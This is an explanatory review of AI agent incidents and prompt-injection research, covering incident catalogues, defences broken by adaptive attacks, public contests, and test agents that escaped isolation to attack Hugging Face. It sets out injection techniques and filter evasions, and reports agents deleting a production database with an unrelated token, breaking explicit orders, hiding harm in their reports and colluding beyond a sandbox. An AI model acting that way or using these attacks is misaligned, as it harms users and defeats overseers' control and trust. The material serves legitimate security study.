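ROGUE-AI, a project at Texas A&M University, collects public reports of agent incidents and rebuilds some of them as experiments. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) counted an event only if an agent acted through a tool and its action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They accepted events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and left out attacks on research prototypes.

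Language models searched the web and found 253 incidents. Another model checked each one against the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own account. It confirmed 168 as first recorded and 76 after a correction. It could not confirm seven, and two contradicted their sources. In one of those two, an agent was said to have deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

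The researchers kept 199 of the 244 confirmed incidents. In each, an action the agent chose had caused the harm, and the researchers could reproduce the incident without training a model. Two models from different companies labelled each incident with a single root cause, and a third settled their disagreements. If a report named several causes, the labellers used the one closest to the agent's decision.

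| Root cause | What happened | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent obeyed text from a web page, email or other outside source, as in prompt injection | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | The agent took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | The agent left the scope of its task in pursuit of its goal | 27 | 10 |
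| Wrong target | The agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | The agent broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 | 7 |
| Four rarer causes | Malicious or altered tools (21), invented facts (6), errors made worse by attempts to recover (2), persuasion in conversation (1) | 30 | 9 |

Of the 199 incidents, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products, and 72 did real harm outside any test. The other 38 come from developers' own evaluations (28) and threat reports about attack campaigns (10).

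The demonstrations and the real incidents had largely different causes. Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 involved an attacker and 76 used prompt injection. Of those 76, 44 disclosed data and 27 changed systems without authorisation. Of the 72 real incidents, 62 had no attacker and only two involved prompt injection. The most common harm was lost data, with 32 cases, followed by disclosed data and escapes from a confined environment, with ten each.

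Wang, Alam and colleagues describe the 62 as cases in which the agent did its task but missed an ordinary hazard. In one, an OpenClaw assistant was told only to suggest which emails to delete. That instruction was lost when the software compacted a long conversation, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails. The description fits that case, but it understates the fault of agents that left the scope of their task (ten of the 72) or broke an explicit order (seven), as Replit's agent did during the code freeze.

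The labels look reliable enough for the main contrast. One of the researchers read 30 incidents chosen at random and agreed with every label for attacker and root cause. A model also relabelled the 72 real incidents without seeing the earlier labels, and its answer on whether there was an attacker matched the earlier label in 66 cases. This check was not fully independent, because the same model had settled the original disagreements. But even if the earlier labels missed an attacker in all six mismatched cases, 56 of the 72 incidents would have had none.

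The catalogue is a poor test of the view that faulty tools and loose permissions matter most. It excludes failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, so a bug like Asana's would not qualify. Labellers could choose "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fitted. If an agent with an overly broad credential deleted the wrong database, the labellers would record the cause as "wrong target", even though a narrower credential would have prevented the incident. Loose permissions therefore played a part in at least the 21 incidents labelled "unchecked authority", and possibly in others.

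### Experiments on reported incidents

To test whether the reported causes produced the harm, the researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each replication gives an agent the original task in a simulated environment. A control version has the same task without the hazard reported as the cause. The hazard's effect is estimated as *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the share of runs with the hazard in which agents cause harm and *p*₀ is the share without it. In one incident, the contents of a user's files were in Apple's cloud, and the computer held only empty placeholders. An agent reorganising the files copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

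Five current models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% of runs without it. At least one of the five repeated the harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). The study's headline figure of 89% also includes replications that worked only with older or weaker models, or after further changes to the simulation.

Replications without an attacker caused harm in 20% to 31% of runs, depending on the model, while those with planted instructions did so in 0% to 28%. The rate was higher without an attacker for all five models. Malicious and altered tools caused harm in 49% to 73% of runs. When every kind of attack is included, runs with an attacker caused harm more often than runs without one for three of the five models, though for two of these the difference was only one or two percentage points. None of these rates measures how often such incidents happen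 in real use, because the researchers chose incidents to cover every class, however rare.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It separates how an event came to light from whether a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. EchoLeak, for instance, counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

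The full registry also covers autonomous physical machines and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output. A subset of 336 records, closer in scope to ROGUE-AI's, contains only events in which a generative AI system took the action itself.

| How the event became public | All records | With real harm | Narrower group | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
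| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly, usually to the vendor | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |

Of the 487 records, 285 are disclosed flaws or research demonstrations, and only five of those involved real harm. This fits ROGUE-AI's finding that demonstrated attacks and real incidents are largely separate. The catalogues differ on how much of the real harm attackers caused. In the registry's narrower group, attacks in the wild caused 44 of the 81 harmful events, and failures without an adversary caused 34. In ROGUE-AI, attackers caused ten of 72.

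Different inclusion rules explain part of the gap. ROGUE-AI excludes agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, while the registry has a category for misuse. ROGUE-AI also counts its ten attack campaigns separately from the 72 incidents, but adding them would still give only 20 attacks, compared with 62 incidents without an attacker. The rest of the gap probably comes from where each team searched and what it counted as one event. "62 of 72" is not a reliable figure for the share of all harm that happens without attackers, because another careful catalogue lists slightly more incidents with attackers than without.

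Kumar and colleagues warn that none of their counts estimates how often agents fail. The share of records involving real harm, for example, depends on who publishes. It is 24% across all 336 records, 31% without one prolific research website that supplied 75 records and no case of real harm, and 40% without the ten largest sources. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

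### What the counts miss

Researchers have good reason to publish the attacks they find, so a catalogue can include attacks that nobody has used against a victim. It can include an accident only if somebody notices the harm and makes it public.

A leak can go unnoticed for months, whereas people notice deletions quickly because something stops working. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a leak that Glow Labs discovered and named PixelLeak. Developers at more than 300 organisations had asked coding agents to prove that a visual fix worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for a proposed change only through a browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some posted the screenshots in public repositories instead.

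At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal account and posted images of a utility company's billing records there. The security team monitored the company's own GitHub organisation and missed the repository. The images were still online when Glow Labs contacted the company.

Automatic scanners miss some leaks too. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found 2,539 passwords, keys and other secrets in public copies of a settings file from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command in that file, including any password the command contains. Scanners look for the typical format of a key, so they often miss an ordinary password in the middle of a command.

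A theft by an attack like SalesBleed can go unnoticed too, and such gaps in the record could reverse the ranking. ROGUE-AI lists 62 harmful accidents and 10 harmful attacks, so attacks would in fact be more common if they were less than about one sixth as likely as accidents to be recorded. For prompt injection alone, with two recorded cases, the ratio would have to be below about one thirty-first. Nobody knows the true ratio. One sixth is conceivable if most thefts stay hidden, but PixelLeak shows that accidents can stay hidden as well, which raises the ratio.

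Catalogues also miss reported incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared samples from two general repositories of AI incidents. One sample had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. If the two repositories had drawn independently from one pool, that pool would contain about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, incidents, and 23 of them would be in neither. The real total is probably higher, because both repositories rely on public reports and tend to pick up the same well-publicised cases.

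Counts also ignore size, because the registry gives a campaign one record however many victims it has. A leak across 300 organisations could therefore count the same as one person's lost mailbox.

Even with these faults, the catalogues give a minimum count of harmful incidents. ROGUE-AI lists 62 in less than two years that did real harm without an attacker, so the danger from agents' ordinary work is not hypothetical. The catalogues can also reveal gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a test with 1,054 cases, and found that every case involves a planted instruction, so passing the test doesn't show whether an agent would delete the wrong database without one.

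### Incidents with several causes

Counting incidents by failure mode works best if each incident has one cause. The ROGUE-AI researchers tested whether this was true of 208 runs in which an agent had done harm. They had the same model redo its choice at the first harmful step of each run five times. Then they repeated the choice with one thing changed, such as adding a warning to a tool's output or removing the request for the harmful step. They counted a change as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

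At least one change met this standard in 118 of the 208 runs, and two or more did in 62. More than half of the runs with a known cause therefore had more than one, and two people could label such a run differently and both be right. In 63 runs, one cause was that the task had asked for the harmful step, and in 53, one was that the agent had never seen the hazard. In another 42, the agent usually took the step even with a warning directly before it.

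Two incidents in real companies raise the same difficulty. For each of them, one can ask which single change would have prevented the harm.

### The missing configuration file

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, published in November 2026, reports a case that NordLayer, a security vendor, found. A quality assurance engineer told a coding agent to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the agent to a configuration file that contained an access token for GitLab, a service for storing and reviewing code. The file also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The agent read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to the outside AI service.

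The agent then found a fresh copy of the project without the file. It retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings the operating system keeps for programs and often include passwords. This exposed more credentials. The agent acknowledged leaking secrets and recommended replacing them.

TechRadar mentions no misuse of the credentials, and NordLayer has an interest in publicising such cases. But the mechanism is simply the agent loop, which passes everything a tool prints to the model.

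Restoring the missing file, which looks like a faulty resource, would have prevented only the last exposure, and the agent would have kept reading the complete file as before. Stopping to ask the engineer for the file would not have undone the earlier leaks either.

A more careful agent could have extracted the GitLab token without printing the rest of the file, or the company could have run the agent in an account that held no other credentials. Either change would have kept the other passwords private, so the leak resulted from both the agent's conduct and its access. Restricting the account is the more dependable fix, because the company has to do it once, while the agent would have to be careful in every session.

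### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

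To delete the volume, the agent searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database along with the backups stored in the same volume. The next morning, rental companies had no record of bookings for the customers at their counters.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains. He writes that Railway did not warn him that the token could also delete volumes, and that users cannot limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. In his words, "every token is effectively root", meaning it has unlimited rights.

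In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events. Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but this token covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

The AI Incident Database calls the token "broadly scoped", and both accounts support that description. If Abdelwahab is right, Crane was wrong to say that tokens could not be limited by environment. But Abdelwahab describes no token limited to an operation such as changing domains, except in a scheme for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. The domains presumably belonged to the live system, so even the narrowest suitable token, one limited to that environment, might still have allowed the deletion.

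The agent's conduct was also at fault. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Even if that guess had been right, nobody had asked it to delete anything or to use a token from an unrelated file. Cursor and PocketOS had both given it safety rules, but they did not stop it.

Any one of several changes would have prevented the deletion or most of its harm. An agent that reported the mismatch and waited would have deleted nothing. If the token had been limited to domains, Railway would have rejected the request. A delay before deletion would have helped even with the same agent and token. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and to the deletion of backups.

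Railway recovered the data. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), this happened two days after the deletion. Crane had written that his latest recoverable backup was three months old, but Abdelwahab explains that the old interface had made the newer backups look unavailable.

A delay would not have helped in the missing-file case, because once a password has left a company's systems, the company can only replace it. The two cases also show how much a count of failures depends on the rules for classifying them. Under ROGUE-AI's rule, PocketOS would probably count as "wrong target", because that is the cause closest to the agent's decision, but Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups.

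### Data that would settle the question

To compare failure modes, researchers would need to know each one's incident rate per hour of agent use and its average loss per incident. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm per hour, so a rare theft could matter more than a frequent small accident. The catalogues have no figures for hours of use, and Kumar and colleagues found that too few sources reported financial losses for an analysis.

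Developers can search their own records for harm instead of waiting for victims to complain. Adaptive Security, a security company, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Because these sessions were tests, the rate of these intrusions can't be applied to office work. But operators could review a random sample of ordinary sessions in the same way, and reviewers would then examine silent leaks as carefully as deletions.

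The reviewers would need complete records of tool calls, because an agent's final message may not report the harm. In ROGUE-AI's experiments, that message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. The reviewers would also need to know what the agent had permission to do. The registry lists tool access as unknown for all 487 records, so nobody can use it to work out how often narrower permissions would have prevented the harm.

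Reviewers would need a large sample to show that a failure is rare. If they find no incident in *n* hours of use, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about 3/*n* per hour. To show that planted instructions cause a theft less than once in 100,000 hours, they would have to examine about 300,000 hours of use without finding one.

Even a precise attack rate might soon be out of date. The accident rate should stay fairly stable while the model, its tools and its work stay the same, but criminals can adopt a technique as soon as it becomes profitable. There may be only two recorded cases of harm from prompt injection because the attack is hard to carry out against a real company, or because thieves still have easier ways to break in.

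## Whether models can learn to ignore planted instructions

If a model reliably ignored instructions planted in emails and web pages, indirect prompt injection would be harmless, whatever access the agent had. Security specialists and AI laboratories disagree about how close training can bring models to that reliability.

David C argues that developers may never prevent prompt injection as fully as they can prevent SQL injection. Filters, training and labels that mark outside text as data are all attempts to add a boundary between instructions and data that the model lacks. He expects some risk to remain, and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" such attacks. The history of SQL injection also worries him. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them, and safer designs became normal only after a decade of data theft.

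The laboratories argue that training and filters can make successful attacks rare enough to manage, but they do not claim to stop them all. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Willison (2026) thinks training has made attacks much harder. He describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that read emails from strangers and did not reveal a file of secrets despite 6,000 attempts to extract it. He still advises against using such an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

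Both sides could be right, since a successful attack can always be possible and still be rare. They disagree about how rare success is when the attacker is skilled and persistent.

### Defences in the model and around it

Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions by their role in the prompt, with text from tools ranked lowest. In the training examples, instructions from different roles conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains a request for a password, and the developers reward the model for summarising the email without following the request.

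An attacker can try to imitate a higher rank. Software can keep the genuine role markers out of an email, but the model may respond to text that looks like them. Ranking also can't determine which requests in a document the agent should carry out. If the bakery emails the wholesaler to move a delivery to Thursday, the agent should probably do so, although the request comes from outside. It should not obey a notice in the same email about a new policy on customer files. Telling the two apart depends on what the wholesaler wants as well as who wrote the words.

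Researchers can also train a model on attacks by collecting or generating planted instructions and rewarding the model for ignoring them. A model trained on a fixed collection mostly learns about the attacks in it, so a laboratory may generate new ones during training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack other models through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI uses the attacking model's attacks to make newer models more resistant. It wanted a stronger attacker partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests.

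Operators can also add a classifier to any model to block input or output that resembles an attack, but it has to be very accurate because nearly all input is harmless. If one email in 10,000 contains an attack and the classifier flags 1% of harmless emails, it will flag about 100 harmless emails for every attack. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still because, as David C points out, there are infinite ways to rephrase "ignore previous instructions".

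### How researchers measure resistance

The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed, depends heavily on who is attacking. A fixed test replays prepared attacks, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and tries new attacks when others fail.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) became a standard test for agents that call tools. It gives the agent simulated work tools and plants instructions in the data those tools return. Developers often tested their defences only against the attacks included with AgentDojo, and some reported attack success rates of 1% or 2%.

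The tests have become harder since then. According to The Decoder, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on agents in a spring 2025 contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, and more than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic later used a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, but retired it when its Claude models almost never failed it, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Anthropic developed the replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. It has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and work on a screen.

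Different tests can rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four agent-safety benchmarks and measured how far the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was only 0.10, which chance could easily produce. Only part of the comparison concerned planted instructions, but the result is a reason not to choose a model based on one score.

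### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They took 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and attacked each with methods adapted to it.

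In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes an attack text, tries it, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better one. One version used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks, changing its weights according to how well they worked. Another used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the more successful texts and has a language model alter them. A third used gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the model's output. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers.

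| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

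Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that task. One attack succeeded by presenting the malicious step as something the agent had to do before it could finish the request, so repeating the request did not help.

The classifiers failed for a similar reason. Protect AI's classifier missed a planted note claiming that company policy required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. The note contained no threat and no order to ignore other instructions. A classifier that blocked such notes would also block a lot of ordinary office correspondence.

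MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text. Attackers who knew this added an instruction for any system summarising the text to ignore the rest. The malicious call then appeared only in the first run, and the attackers' success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

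Training on known attacks did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, which was trained this way, the attacks supplied with AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. In that work, training gave meaningful protection only if it kept searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. OpenAI's self-play resembles that approach, so MetaSecAlign's failure does not show that GPT-Red's training will fail.

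The experiment deliberately favoured the attackers. They had ample computing power, and some of the automated attacks received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker who sends one email to a company gets no such help, but can often buy the same product and practise on it. The researchers also tested each defence by itself, and two of the 12 (RPO and Circuit Breakers) were mainly meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden content. They accept that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the results show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test is not good evidence that a defence works, because defences with such rates failed badly once attackers tried to break them.

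### A public contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The participants planted text in emails, files and web pages that an agent would read. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its answer to the user. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and the planted text makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

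Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.5% is an average over all scenarios. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company considering Opus 4.5 for a particular use would want to know whether that use resembles one of those 13 scenarios.

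One attack template, which told the model it was in a simulation and supplied a fake control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that broke strong models also worked on weaker ones. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the selected attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

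Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. However, the contest excluded attacks that develop over several exchanges and offered only $40,000 in prizes, far less than some thefts would bring in. Gray Swan's next contest, announced in October 2026, has $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The company ran the earlier contest with money from AI laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, but participants did not know which model they were attacking, which reduces the scope for bias.

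### Figures for the 2026 models

Laboratories publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The table combines figures from these cards with results from Gray Swan's public tracker.

| Model | Test conditions | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Work on a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
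| Claude Opus 4.6 | Work on a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Work on a screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, safeguards off | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, safeguards on | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark of 1,130 attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark of 1,130 attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
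| GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmark of 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average | 3.77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from a February 2026 card. The model resisted every attack in a coding environment but gave way to about one in six single attempts when it worked through a graphical interface, so the setting matters a great deal. Willison's 6,000 failed emails involved the same model.

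The type of attacker also matters. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5% of single attempts on the benchmark, but the success rate was 7.03% in a coding test with an adaptive attack program, VentureBeat reported. The two tests used different tasks, so the attacker may not explain the whole difference. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes low figures for Opus 5 from the model's card. These figures come from the benchmark, which uses a set of existing attacks, so they are good evidence of progress against known techniques but weaker evidence about new ones.

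Anthropic also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of browser tasks, the result would still be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of all such tasks.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often, which suggests that models are better at limiting a user's authority than at judging a document. OpenAI reported a similar gap in October for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct and 97.13% of indirect attacks, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The GPT-5.6 version called Luna did better than Sol in OpenAI's indirect tests, but Sol was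 the most resistant GPT-5.6 version on the benchmark Anthropic used, so which model looks safest depends partly on each laboratory's choice of test.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids some of this by running the same tests on many companies' models and keeping the test items private, so that developers cannot train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest attack success rates in late 2026, with Anthropic's close behind. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download, succeeded within 15 attempts in 94.3% of cases. Training can evidently make a very large difference, but an agent benefits only if its operator chooses a model that has been trained this way.

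### One attempt and a hundred

Even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high risk over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds passes one half at 69 attempts and reaches about 63% at 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic treated a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

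Repeated attempts are not independent, as results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have risen faster, to 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

One explanation is that some test cases are much harder to break than others. Suppose 63% of the cases are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and attacks on the other 37% never succeed. A single attempt then succeeds 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%, of the time. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰), or 34%, after ten attempts and to 63% after 100, by which point nearly every vulnerable case has been broken. These assumptions nearly reproduce all three reported figures, though other mixtures of easy and hard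 cases could too.

Whenever vulnerability varies in this way and nothing else links the attempts, the formula overstates the average chance of a break. Other links between attempts help the attacker. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed than the first, and a text that has worked once is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had come from, at least half succeeded a second time. An attacker could make thousands of attempts on a private copy of a product to find one such text, then send it to thousands of the product's users. The risk to those users depends on how often the finished attack works, not on the average success rate of the attempts made to find it.

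Failed attacks can also help defenders. David C expects most attackers to need practice, and recommends logging failed tool calls so that a company can detect an attack before it succeeds. This only helps if the attacker practises on the company's own system.

### Whether low rates carry over to products

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was genuine. Another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on the "Act without asking" mode.

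Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) summarises the other three studies. One team used an email to plant false instructions in an agent's long-term memory. Another showed that fewer than ten malicious training examples could make a model write vulnerable code while otherwise appearing to work normally. PromptArmor found that connectors, the tools that link an agent to outside services, often gain new functions through updates the user does not control.

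Only the memory attack clearly depends on the weakness that the laboratory rates measure. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still have read the mail after a forged click, because the software presented the click as the user's own. The demonstrations are therefore consistent with the low rates, but they show that a low rate does not measure a product's overall security.

Another July study, which used planted text, reached the same conclusion. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own code repositories, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). To attack Anthropic's agent, he put commands in a proposed code change, within what looked like a bug report. The agent ran them and posted the output, including secrets, in the discussion. Meged regards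 the injection as only the "delivery mechanism" and blames the surrounding software, which approved each command because it looked safe and then published the result by default. Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported, and he used each fix to work out where to look next.

A test can miss a danger entirely. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested Claude Code's automatic approval mode against prompt injection, running 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger then attacked it in August and succeeded in about 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

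Rehberger asked the agent to summarise a web page that he controlled. The page blocked the agent's usual way of reading it, so the agent tried a command-line tool, which led it to download an archive. The agent refused to run a program in the archive and wrote its own script instead. But it ran the script in the unpacked folder, where Rehberger had placed a file with the same name as a standard component, and the script loaded his file instead. He had not told the model to do anything harmful, so a defence against planted instructions had nothing to detect.

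Zenity's browser research, presented at the Black Hat security conference in August, challenges the low rates more directly because it relied on planted text. It covered products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. In one test, a web page caused OpenAI's Atlas browser to message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. Atlas's filters looked for threats in English, so the researchers used another language. They also told the agent that it was in a test with imaginary users. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that the researchers made the Claude browser extension send phishing emails and Gemini in Chrome delete a user's cloud servers.

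The comparison with the newest system cards is weaker because Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January, and OpenAI has strengthened its protections since. The accounts disagree about which product did best, with Gulf News naming Atlas and SC Media naming Chrome with Gemini. The research shows that planted text worked in products people were using, but it gives no success rate for the current models.

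### Results that would move each side

Failed attacks can't prove that a model has no weakness left, but enough of them could make the sceptics' point matter less in practice. In a convincing test, skilled attackers would know how every safeguard works, have months to practise on a finished product and compete for a prize comparable to what a theft would earn. Showing a success rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 representative attempts, all of them failures. The contest with 13 models had fewer attempts than that in total, and only about 12,000 were against Opus 4.5. David C's argument would no longer hold if someone built a useful model that enforced a boundary between instructions and data, as databases do.

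The laboratories' case would be weakened most if adaptive attacks raised attack success rates against the newest models as much as they did against the 12 defences in 2025. A series of confirmed thefts from products with well-trained models and working filters would also weaken it considerably. PromptArmor already claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks. It calls the benchmark the only known one to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker lists an attack success rate of 2.5% for that model. PromptArmor sells security services, so its results would be more convincing if independent researchers reproduced them.

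## Who was at fault when test agents entered real systems

In 2026, several organisations that develop or test AI found that their agents had entered real computer systems without permission. Most of the agents were taking tests of hacking skill, and no outside attacker had planted instructions for them. People who blame the agents point out that some carried on after recognising that a target was off limits. Others blame the operators, arguing that the agents had been told to hack, were running without their usual safeguards and could get out of the test environment.

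### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case involved ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not plan to release. It wanted to measure the most these models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards on the models it offers customers. It intended each agent to work alone, with no access to the internet.

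The agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service for installing software, and through that service they reached one another and then the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what they did next. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

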